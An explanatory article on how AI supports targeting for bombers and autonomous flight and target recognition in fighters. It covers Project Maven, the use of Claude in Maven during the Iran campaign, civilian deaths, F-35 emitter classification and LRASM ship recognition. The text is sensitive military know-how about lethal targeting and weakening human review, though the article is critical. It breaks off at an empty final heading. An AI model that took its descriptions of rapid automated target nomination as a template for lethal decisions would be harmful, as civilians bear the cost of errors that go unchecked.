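# AI in combat aircraft: targeting for bombers and autonomous flight in fighters

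## What does AI do in a bomber or a fighter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in combat aircraft is software that does work pilots and intelligence staff used to do themselves. It can pick out possible targets in satellite pictures, identify objects in radar data, guide a missile in its last seconds of flight, or fly the aircraft. Air forces automated some of this work decades ago with software that follows rules written by engineers. Newer software learns a task from examples or practice. Bombers and fighters use AI differently because they do different jobs against different kinds of target.

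### Two kinds of aircraft

A bomber carries a heavy load of bombs or missiles over long distances to hit targets on land or at sea. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026), a B-52 can fly 8,800 miles without refuelling and carry 70,000 pounds of weapons, while the stealthy B-2, whose shape and materials make it hard for radar to detect, carries 40,000 pounds. Both can carry nuclear weapons. A fighter is smaller and far more agile. Its main job is to shoot down other aircraft or keep them away, though most modern fighters also attack ground targets.

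Most of a bomber's targets don't move, and the flight to reach them is long, so planners choose most targets before take-off. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes how air tasking orders set out crews' missions. Each order covers about 24 hours, and staff usually prepare it over the preceding 72 to 96 hours. About five orders are therefore in progress at any time: one that crews are flying, three at different stages of preparation, and at least one earlier order whose results analysts are still assessing.

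The Air Force calls this deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staff identify too late to include in the order. The Air Force warns against equating the first with buildings and the second with vehicles. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a building may become a target only when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives there. Bombers also deal with moving targets. The Congressional Research Service reports that a new radar should let the B-52 track them on the surface and in the air.

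An order can schedule a fighter patrol three days ahead, but it can't list the enemy aircraft the patrol will meet. If they fight beyond visual range, pilots use sensors and missiles and may never see each other. Within visual range, they fight a dogfight, in which each pilot tries to turn into a position to shoot from and the positions change from one second to the next.

### The kill chain

An attack on a bunker or a jet goes through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call this sequence the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force describes it for dynamic targets, but holds that planned attacks follow essentially the same steps on a different timeline.

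Suppose an air force suspects that its enemy is hiding anti-ship missiles in a valley. In the find step, a satellite photographs the valley, and image-recognition software marks fresh earthworks and a line of trucks that were absent from last week's pictures. An analyst decides whether to investigate further. The fix step establishes what the object is and exactly where it is. Software aligns the pictures with radar images and intercepted radio signals and computes coordinates, while analysts judge whether the site contains missile bunkers or is something else, such as a quarry. In the track step, software keeps comparing new pictures with old ones, and an analyst watches for changes that matter, because the trucks may leave and civilians may arrive even though the bunkers stay put.

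The target step can be the longest. Staff make a target nomination, which is a proposal to attack the site. Software can rank the site against other nominations, match it with the aircraft and weapons available, and estimate the damage to nearby houses. People check the proposal against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and within what limits forces may fight. A commander then approves or refuses it. For a planned mission, the authority to engage then normally passes to the bomber crew. During the engage step, an autopilot can hold the route and a computer can calculate the release point. The crew confirm that their orders still stand and release the missile. To assess the result, software compares pictures from before and after the attack, and analysts decide whether the site needs another one.

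In a hypothetical intercept, an unknown aircraft heads towards two fighters on patrol. Radar software finds it by separating its echo from the clutter. Fixing it requires combat identification, which the U.S. Air Force divides into levels: whether the aircraft is friendly, hostile or neutral, then its type, then, where possible, its intent. Software can query the aircraft's transponder and compare its radar echo and radio emissions with stored examples. The pilot, or a controller in a radar aircraft further back, decides whether the identification is good enough to act on. Software maintains the track by combining data from both fighters' sensors. If it loses the track, the crews may have to fix the aircraft again, or even find it again.

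In the target step, software calculates whether the other aircraft is within missile range and suggests which fighter should shoot. The pilot checks the rules of engagement and may need clearance from the controller. The pilot then fires, the missile homes in by itself, and the pilot assesses the shot by watching the radar track. If the missile misses, the aircraft may close to within visual range and have to dogfight. In recent experiments, dogfights have been flown by AI agents, software that reads the aircraft's situation and chooses its manoeuvres.

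The strike took days and a large staff, while the intercept took minutes and one or two people made most of the decisions. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that acting faster leaves less time to coordinate with friendly forces and to consider fuse settings and the direction of attack, and that there may be no jamming aircraft to protect the crew. Commanders have to weigh these drawbacks against the risk of missing the target altogether.

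### Where the software sits

AI can be used at four points in the chain, three in the air and one on the ground. On the ground, headquarters staff build the target list with decision-support systems, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, which gather data and recommend options to a person who decides. A bomber with no AI on board can therefore attack a target that AI helped to select.

Automatic target recognition software detects and classifies objects in data from the aircraft's radar, infrared sensors or cameras. Its output may be only a label on the pilot's screen, but a wrong label still matters if the pilot has ten seconds to act on it.

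Software also works in the weapon after release. Some missiles lock on to their target only after leaving the aircraft, so the crew choose the target but the missile's own sensor, the seeker, has to pick it out. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on the subject, treats such a missile as semi-autonomous only if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that nothing except the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. Under the policy, a crew can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of that model" does not count as a selection. A missile that searches for anything of a given type is therefore not semi-autonomous, even if the hardware is the same.

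Flight autonomy is software that keeps an uncrewed aircraft flying and follows a commanded path, such as climbing to 30,000 feet, turning north and holding a set speed. Mission autonomy is software that decides how to carry out a tactical task. If ordered to intercept the unidentified aircraft in the example above, it would work out the path, including when to turn and which of two aircraft should fly high. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets for flying with crewed fighters, need both kinds of software.

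### Automation and learned systems

A lot of the computing in a combat aircraft involves no machine learning. A simple autopilot compares the measured altitude with the altitude the pilot set and moves the controls to reduce the difference. Many homing missiles follow a rule called proportional navigation, which turns the missile at a rate proportional to how fast the line of sight to the target is rotating. If that line stops rotating while the distance keeps shrinking, the missile and the target are on a collision course. An engineer can read this one-line rule and predict what the missile will do.

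Engineers train a learned system instead of writing its rules. They supply examples, or a score to maximise, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the results are good enough. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) describes how this works on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI agents have flown in mock dogfights. According to its operators, the software learns from millions of data points in a simulator, engineers try the result in real flight, and the flight data go back into the simulator for more training. The aircraft's chief test pilot said that until you actually fly, "it's all guesswork". The practical difference from the autopilot is roughly that nobody can tell from the finished numbers how the aircraft will behave in a situation the training left out, so testers have to try it, and try again after retraining.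 The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy requires new tests when machine learning changes how a weapon operates.

The AI in a bomber or fighter is probably not the kind behind chatbots. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Department of Defense is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model, the class of large general-purpose system behind the leading chatbots, inside autonomous weapons. This does not rule out their use in secret programmes.

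### Who decides, and about what

People in this field describe human control by the person's place in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the software acts while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the software acts without further intervention once someone switches it on. For weapons, the Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the Department of Defense's terms "semi-autonomous", "human-supervised autonomous" and "autonomous".

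The categories depend on the person's role in selecting and engaging targets, and have little to do with how advanced the software is. A defensive gun running on hand-written rules can count as autonomous, while a missile with a learned image recogniser can count as semi-autonomous if the crew picked its target. American policy does not forbid fully autonomous weapons or require a person to hold the controls. It does require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as human involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used.

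These terms are not firmly defined. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the categories within it. The Pentagon also revised its unpublished guidance on choosing targets in April 2026, and Bloomberg News saw the document. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action towards ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both can be true, because the guidance is about the future and the official was talking about the present.

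An aircraft can have different arrangements for flying and for firing, so whether a human is in the loop has to be asked separately for each. When AI flew the X-62A with Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, in the front seat, the software chose the turns. Kendall told Copp that there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. An uncrewed jet could follow the same pattern, manoeuvring without anyone approving its turns but needing a person's consent for every missile. The reverse also happens, when a pilot flies by hand and fires a missile that reaches its target without further help. The Department of Defense makes the same distinction in its policy, which covers armed aircraft but not unarmed ones, however much they fly themselves. Crew size is a separate question. Officials have reportedly said that the new B-21 bomber could fly with nobody aboard, but the Congressional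 Research Service reports that the Air Force is concentrating on operations with two pilots.

### The claims and the worries

Supporters expect AI to speed up attacks, allow larger fleets and make crews safer. NDTV reports that the Pentagon, in its revised guidance, predicts AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it. Smaller, cheaper uncrewed jets would let an air force buy more aircraft for the same money, and Copp reported in 2024 that the US Air Force was planning a fleet of more than 1,000. Uncrewed jets could also go in first against enemy air defences, with no pilot aboard to be killed.

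Critics worry that software will pick the wrong target. A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would make commanders check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source for its first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Critics also worry that an AI pilot will fly unsafely, because it may behave unpredictably in a fast-changing fight and, as Becher points out in *AI Fighter Jets Are Here*, could crash into a crewed aircraft working beside it. They also worry that human control will become weak or nominal, which the International Committee of the Red Cross has described as "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software".

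## How does AI help choose what a bomber attacks?

AI helps choose a bomber's targets mostly at headquarters. The aircraft receives a set of coordinates, and the crew may be unable to tell whether an analyst or a program first found the target. The US military's main system for this work is the Maven Smart System. An unusual amount of public information about it is available, although much of it comes from the Pentagon and from Palantir, the company that builds the software.

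### From drone video to a targeting system

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project in its early years, estimated that analysts spent about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and the other 97 per cent assembling the data.

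Google was an early partner and left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took its place and built the map-based interface that became the Maven Smart System. The first algorithms worked badly. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, described an early trial in Somalia in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The software judged each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered as it found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. Analysts found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software. Some sceptics began to change their minds after an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had spotted, but Manson says the technology stayed "extremely shonky for years after that". *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found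 no evidence that the Somali experiments reduced harm to civilians.

People now use the name "Maven" for two things. NGA Maven is a set of computer-vision models from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform, which displays the models' output alongside other intelligence and lets staff act on it. The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 for 2026, but it extrapolated that figure from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

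### From a detection to a mission file

The suspected missile site in the valley would be one of a great many detections in this system. Whitworth (2025), speaking as NGA's director in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, spoke of millions of detections a day. Computer-vision models search satellite pictures and drone video for objects that resemble the labelled examples in their training data. When a model finds one, the platform draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen and labels it. The models can also count vehicles or people, which used to take analysts hours.

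Other intelligence goes on the same map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version in 2024. An analyst studying the valley could therefore compare the yellow box with radar images and intercepted signals without changing systems. CSIS reports that before Maven, analysts sometimes had to collect printouts from terminals in different places to make such comparisons.

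The analyst then accepts or rejects the label. CSIS describes this step as quick and straightforward, but that helps only if the analyst actually checks the label. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each object.

If the label stands, staff can nominate the site for attack and ask what should attack it. An algorithm called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender ranks the available aircraft and weapons, and the user chooses from the list. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* lists other factors, including what each aircraft is carrying, which weapon suits the target and where friendly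 troops are. For the valley, the algorithm might rank a bomber that is already airborne with the right bombs ahead of a closer fighter that would have to refuel first.

Central Command tried a recommendation engine in exercises in late 2023. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said such systems "frequently fell short" of people in proposing the order of attack or the best weapon, according to Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* (February 2024). CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since then, but offers no newer comparison between the software's recommendations and those of human planners.

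Lawyers and commanders review the proposal next, but officials have published much less about this stage. CSIS describes demonstrations in which a user picks an aircraft and orders the strike from the same screen, but it doesn't explain where the legal review fits. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, cites a report in *The Week* that Maven can apply automated legal reasoning to the grounds for a strike. If so, software helps check proposals as well as make them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says that people always make the final decision on what to shoot. They may have little time to make it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that the windows for reviewing the intelligence are "exceedingly small".

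An approved target still has to get into a bomber's mission file, the data a crew load for the flight, such as the route and the coordinates for each weapon. Maven already has similar links to Army systems. Sandboxx News reports that Maven had generated fire missions for artillery during operations in the Middle East by 2023, and gained a connection to the Army's flight-planning software in June 2025.

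Planned bomber missions also have to wait for the air tasking order. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the military could adopt AI to help plan these orders, and that this could shorten the three-day cycle. The main obstacle it found was access to data, because much of what the software would need is in individual units' PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets. Even if staff can choose a target in minutes, they may still need days to schedule a bomber to attack it, unless they handle it as a dynamic target.

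A faster supply of targets matters more to a bomber than to most fighters because a bomber can hit more of them in one flight. Axios' *U.S. deploys B-1 bomber as attacks on Iran intensify* (2026) gives the B-1's load as two dozen 2,000-pound bombs. If they are satellite-guided, each can go to a different place, so one flight may need 24 sets of coordinates. A basic satellite-guided bomb steers to the coordinates it received and has no sensor to detect that a supposed missile bunker is actually a quarry, so someone has to catch that mistake before take-off.

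### What the language models add

Maven also uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to the government's classified networks, and Maven has since used Claude for its language functions. In 2026, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude.

Language models let an analyst question the system in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and identify patterns over time. In the valley, a vision model might mark trucks in 40 separate pictures, and a language model might identify that the trucks arrive every Tuesday night. Batir also said the models help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and work out possible responses.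 Palantir's documents, which CSIS reviewed, describe tools for analysing uploaded files and for handling the paperwork of sharing intelligence with allies.

Other accounts describe the models as more directly involved in choosing targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can ask the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that Maven with Claude suggested targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Neither account distinguishes Claude's work from that of the rest of Maven. The coordinates, for instance, presumably came from imagery or an existing database, and the language model only retrieved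 them.

NGA officials credit the language models with a fivefold increase in the number of targets per day, according to Hvylya's summary of a *WIRED* extract from Manson's book. CSIS attributes a similar claim about targeting speed to one anonymous NGA official. Neither source cites a published test to support the claim.

### The strikes of 2 February 2024

On 2 February 2024, US bombers and fighters attacked seven facilities in Iraq and Syria as part of the American response to an attack in Jordan that had killed three US service members five days earlier. Later that month, Moore told Bloomberg News that machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 air strikes. Bloomberg called her comments the strongest known confirmation that the US military was using computer vision to identify targets that it then hit.

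Moore said that Central Command used Maven to help find possible targets, but not to verify them or to launch weapons, and that a person checked the result of every step involving AI. Central Command had tried the algorithms in exercises for a year and began using them in real operations after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, when it needed to find large numbers of rocket launchers. Bloomberg reported that bombers took part in strikes for which AI had helped to find targets. It did not report which aircraft hit which targets, so it is unclear from its account whether any bomber hit something that the software had found.

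The military may not know whether AI was involved in a particular strike. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with *The Independent*, identified a civilian who died in the strikes as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. He was standing a few metres from a parked car when a US weapon hit it. The Pentagon had already acknowledged one civilian death. When Airwars asked whether AI was to blame, a military spokesperson first replied that there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process, then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

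These statements are hard to reconcile, and the second is probably more informative. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says they have not examined the technology used to select the target. Unless someone records which nominations began with an algorithm, no one can later compare their accuracy with that of the rest.

### The war with Iran

Some bomber raids need little help finding targets. In June 2025, seven B-2s each dropped two very large bombs, made to reach deeply buried structures, on Iranian nuclear facilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Bomber Era Arrives* (2025). Governments had watched these large fixed sites for years. In the campaign that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, by contrast, the US military attacked thousands of places in a few weeks. RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls the American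 part, Operation Epic Fury, an AI-accelerated operation of unprecedented tempo.

US officials were open about using AI but slower to name the product. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported in the first week that Central Command was using various AI tools to manage its data. Cooper said the same in a video on 11 March and added that the tools let leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. Neither he nor his command named Maven, but Manson told Hendrix that her reporting confirmed the military was using it, with both computer vision and Claude.

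On 12 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven to a Palantir conference. As Klare recounts it, the system combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to attack each target, and proposed a direction of attack and a weapon. By October, defence officials were crediting Maven by name with helping to identify and strike targets in the war, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, citing a *Defense News* report.

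Officials have published far less about how well Maven worked. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war. Without their figures, outsiders can't tell how often analysts rejected its labels or how many of its nominations were wrong.

Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* lists all three types of American bomber, the B-1, B-2 and B-52, among the aircraft that flew in the first 100 hours, alongside several kinds of fighter. Axios reports that B-1s hit missile bases, command centres, weapons stores and air defences during Epic Fury. Fighting resumed in July after a pause, and on 21 July a B-1 flew from Britain to strike Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps targets. Central Command's statement on that day's attacks did not mention the bomber, and Axios could not establish what it had hit.

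The link between Maven and the bombers is an inference, because Axios does not mention Maven and neither CSIS nor Klare mentions bombers. The inference is strong, though, since the bombers flew in a campaign whose target lists Maven helped to produce, and they attacked the kinds of target on those lists. It is not known how many of the bombers' targets Maven first flagged.

### What the numbers count

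People quote several figures as proof of Maven's speed. Some count staff, some count decisions and some count places that weapons hit.

| Figure | Who states it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matching more than 2,000 | A 2024 CSET publication, according to CSET; repeated by Whitworth | Staff in an exercise |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Whitworth, describing an Army goal | Targets chosen or dismissed |
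| Under 100 targets a day, then 1,000, then 5,000 | NGA officials, as reported by Manson | Targets processed, according to GZERO Media; targets hit, according to Hvylya |
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran | Central Command, in Bloomberg Government | Targets struck |
| More than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours | Defence officials, in UA.News | Targets identified and struck with Maven's help |
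| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days | The White House, in Klare | Targets struck |
| 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks | CSIS, in Al-Monitor | Pace of the strike campaign |

The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. With Maven, a cell of about 20 matched the performance of the team that had handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises leave out much of what a war involves, and public accounts don't explain how the assessors measured performance. Hvylya, citing *The Economist*, reports a smaller saving from Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps. He said that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, compared with a hundredth in Scarlet Dragon. Both figures could be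 right, because planning a whole war is a bigger job than running one targeting cell.

Whitworth said that Army leaders were trying to use Maven to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. Airwars and Sandboxx News both present this goal as something the system can already do, and Sandboxx News describes the decisions as nominations. Whitworth's wording included decisions to dismiss a target, so even a unit that met the goal might nominate far fewer than 1,000 targets an hour.

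The figure of 5,000 a day makes sense only as a count of targets processed. The White House total averages about 340 targets struck per day, and even on the first day of the war the count was only a little over 1,000. A military that can process 5,000 targets a day still needs enough aircraft, bombs and refuelling tankers to attack them, and enough real targets. O'Connor writes that by July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

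The first day's total is the best-supported figure for actual attacks, but it is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it seems. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper himself, in Bloomberg Government, described the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war, when Maven did not exist. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile, though he may have been measuring something other than targets per day. Manson cautioned that 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI".

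Staff also have time to prepare an opening attack, so they probably nominated many of those targets well before it began. At least one target's listing was years old. The first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab that an outdated intelligence database still listed as a military site, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The number of targets struck in 24 hours therefore doesn't show how many the software found in that time.

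A smaller claim from NGA is easier to interpret. Whitworth said that computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40 per cent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. That gain is much less than tenfold and applies to one step of the work. None of these figures shows how many nominations commanders refused. A refusal rate would give some idea of whether human reviewers were catching mistakes or merely passing targets along.

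### AI aboard the bomber

On the public record, the American military uses AI in bombing almost entirely before the aircraft takes off. The Congressional Research Service's briefing on the bomber fleet describes new engines and a new radar for the B-52, and better communications and displays for the B-2. It does not mention AI that selects targets aboard any of the bombers.

Radars can track moving targets without machine learning, so the B-52's new radar isn't evidence that the bomber uses AI. The radar is also some way from entering service. The Congressional Research Service reports that the first B-52 to carry it crashed in June 2026, killing eight crew members, and that the Air Force is reportedly modifying a second test aircraft.

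The B-21 is the American bomber most likely to get such software. It has an open-systems architecture, which uses standard connections so that engineers can add new programs without redesigning the rest of the system. The Air Force chose this design to speed up software changes in general. It would also make AI easier to install, but it is not evidence that the Air Force has installed any. Much about the aircraft is secret, however, so it could carry AI that no public briefing mentions. The clearest exception to the general pattern is in the weapons a bomber carries, such as anti-ship missiles that select a ship on their own.

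Russia is developing a stealth bomber, the PAK DA, and China is developing another, the H-20. Neither government publishes briefings like those Congress receives on American bombers, so claims about AI aboard their aircraft are harder to check, and the American pattern may not hold for them.

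## How do aircraft and missiles recognise a target?

An aircraft or a missile recognises a target by comparing its sensors' measurements with a record of known objects. The record may be a library compiled by engineers or, as with Maven's vision models, a set of numbers a model learned from examples. An analyst who is unsure about a satellite picture can ask for another, but a fighter pilot may have only seconds to judge an identification, and a missile may have to identify its target without anyone checking the result.

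### From measurement to identification

Most modern air combat takes place beyond visual range, so pilots need sensors to tell friend from foe, as Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) explains. Radar measures an object's distance, direction and closing speed, and the echo's pattern can give clues to the object's shape. An infrared sensor measures heat and gives a precise direction, but usually no distance. Other antennas pick up signals from radars and communications equipment (called "emitters" in the military) and measure features such as frequency and the interval between pulses. The F-35, an American stealth fighter, carries a radar, antennas for detecting emitters and a warning system that covers every direction, according to The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026).

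Software then works out which measurements belong to the same object, a process called fusion. Suppose the radar detects an echo 40 miles to the north and the antennas pick up a fighter's radar signal from almost the same direction. If the echo and the signal keep moving together, the software merges them into one track, a running estimate of where the object is and where it is going. Even when every sensor works perfectly, the software may match the fighter's signal to the wrong echo, such as that of an airliner flying in front of it. Software has also flown the experimental X-62A on intercepts using a sensor's targeting data, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

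A classifier takes the measurements in the track and scores them against each type it has on record. It might give 80 per cent to one model of fighter, 15 per cent to another and 5 per cent to everything else. The display shows the leading type if its score passes a threshold, and "unknown" if it doesn't. Lowering the threshold produces fewer unknowns but more wrong labels. The type doesn't establish whose aircraft it is, since both sides may fly the same model. Mistakes at this stage can kill friendly crews, as in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft.

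An aircraft can use its library to identify only the signals already stored there. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, describes a case from the F-35 patrols along NATO's eastern border in 2022. Intelligence reports placed an SA-20, a Russian anti-aircraft missile system, at a particular spot, and the pilots knew it was there, but the jet did not identify it. Their commander thought it might be operating in a "war reserve mode", a radar setting that a military keeps unused in peacetime so that nobody can record it. The F-35 flagged the signal as unidentified, ground staff updated the data, and NATO aircraft could then recognise and locate the system.

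The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in Florida handles such updates for the US Air Force. It analyses new signals and sends out revised mission data files, which hold the aircraft's library. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) reports that an update can take months for older aircraft, but hours for a growing number of systems.

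### Project Overwatch

Lockheed Martin (2026), which builds the F-35, announced in February that it had tested a learned classifier in flight. The test, called Project Overwatch, was at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Lockheed Martin says its model "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters", meaning it chose between several possible sources for the same signal. The company also says this was the first time a tactical AI model had produced its own combat identification on a pilot's display in flight. The model was small enough to run on the F-35's own computers.

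The announcement doesn't name the emitters, but The Aviationist suggests they were air-defence radars, because the range near Nellis has real air-defence equipment and machines that imitate many other systems. If so, the model was learning to recognise threats on the ground, and the test shows little about how well it could tell one fighter from another.

A company spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot saw the existing system's identification and the model's together, in the same format. The Jerusalem Post reports that the pilot still reviews the output and is entirely responsible for the decision. Lockheed Martin has not described any decision that the pilot made because of the model, such as turning away from a radar or continuing towards it. It claims that the model reduced the pilot's "decision making latency", but gives no times with and without the model.

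After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, spent minutes retraining the model to recognise the new class of emitter, and loaded the updated model for the next flight. The Air Force's own updates take hours or months, but the comparison isn't fair because the minutes cover only the retraining. Trevithick points out that nobody outside the company knows how long the engineers needed to get the data off the aircraft and the new model back on. The company also doesn't explain who checked the automatic labels, and the model would have learned any that were wrong.

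Most importantly, Lockheed Martin has not published how often the model was right, how often it gave a confident label to something harmless, or how many emitters it encountered. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether the model did better than the system already in the aircraft. The company says it will expand the training to improve "reliability and accuracy".

Lockheed Martin funded the project itself, without an Air Force contract, according to Breaking Defense. The company says only that the results inform "potential integration pathways", so operational F-35s may not get the model soon, or at all. The longer-term aim in this field is an aircraft that can analyse an unknown signal, choose a response and update its own library during a mission. Overwatch still relied on people to retrain the model on the ground between flights.

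### A missile that looks for its ship

The B-1B bomber can carry the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which has to recognise its target after the crew release it. The target coordinates the crew had at launch are out of date when the missile arrives because the ship has moved. A missile flying at 500 knots takes 36 minutes to cover 300 nautical miles, and in that time a ship sailing at 25 knots can travel 15 nautical miles in any direction.

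The LRASM missile flies by satellite navigation to an initial point, then uses its own sensors to locate, identify and steer into the target, according to *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, an assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. Naval News' *BAE Systems Receives $117 Million Contract for Next-Gen LRASM Missile Seekers* (2021) lists a radio-frequency sensor and an infrared sensor. Defense Media Network describes the radio sensor as passive, so it picks up a ship's transmissions without sending out a signal, and says the infrared seeker has automatic scene and target matching.

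The missile carries descriptions of ships in what DOT&E calls a threat target library. Matching software generally measures features of each ship the missile finds, such as its length, the position of its masts and the hot areas around its funnels, and computes how closely they fit the assigned target seen from that angle. Radio signals can also narrow the search, because a warship's radar differs from a fishing boat's. If a warship switches its radar off, the missile has to rely more on the infrared picture. The military has not published how the missile combines these clues or how close a match it requires.

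In a 2013 test, a B-1 released an LRASM off California. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that the missile followed a planned route for about half the distance, then switched to autonomous guidance, detected a moving 260-foot target ship and hit it. AIN's *Six of Six for LRASM as Service Entry Nears* (2018) reported that all six air-launched firings completed by March 2018 achieved their objectives. The target that month was a remotely controlled vessel with containers stacked to resemble a ship's superstructure. But DOT&E wrote that in trials from the B-1B the missile had engaged the target ship "with limitations", and that the limited testing in the 2018 fiscal year was only partially successful. The missile entered service on the B-1B in December 2018.

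The Navy began using a newer version in November 2023, before the missile's dedicated operational tests. In a development test in March 2024, crews tried a salvo of four against a moving target. In its report on that fiscal year, DOT&E concluded that the missile could hit a target under the "benign" conditions of the tests, but that there was too little data to judge its effectiveness in combat. It asked the Navy for more realistic trials. Hitting a known vessel at a test range shows that the missile can find a shape it has on record, but is weaker evidence that it can pick out one warship among merchant ships and decoys. DOT&E planned to put its full assessment in a classified report.

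Published accounts disagree on whether to call any of this AI. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, from the US Navy's air systems command, refers to "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" that find specific targets from imprecise cues. *LRASM*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, also uses the word "semi-autonomously", while DARPA called the guidance autonomous. A 2025 headline in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics calls the missile AI-enabled: *Air Force orders artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled anti-ship missiles with imaging infrared sensors*. Dyess Air Force Base's *AGM-158 Joint Air to Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM)* credits LRASM's parent missile, which attacks targets on land, with "automatic target recognition" but doesn't call it AI.

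Part of the disagreement arises because the terms describe different things. Under US policy, a missile that searches for a ship its crew assigned can count as "semi-autonomous". DARPA was describing the second half of the flight, when nobody was steering. Neither term specifies how the recognition software works. Engineers can write matching rules by hand or train a model on thousands of ship images, and either way the missile finds the ship without help. The Navy and DOT&E descriptions don't specify which method LRASM uses. If it uses only hand-written rules, the newer term "AI-enabled" describes an old technique.

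### Why most alarms can be false

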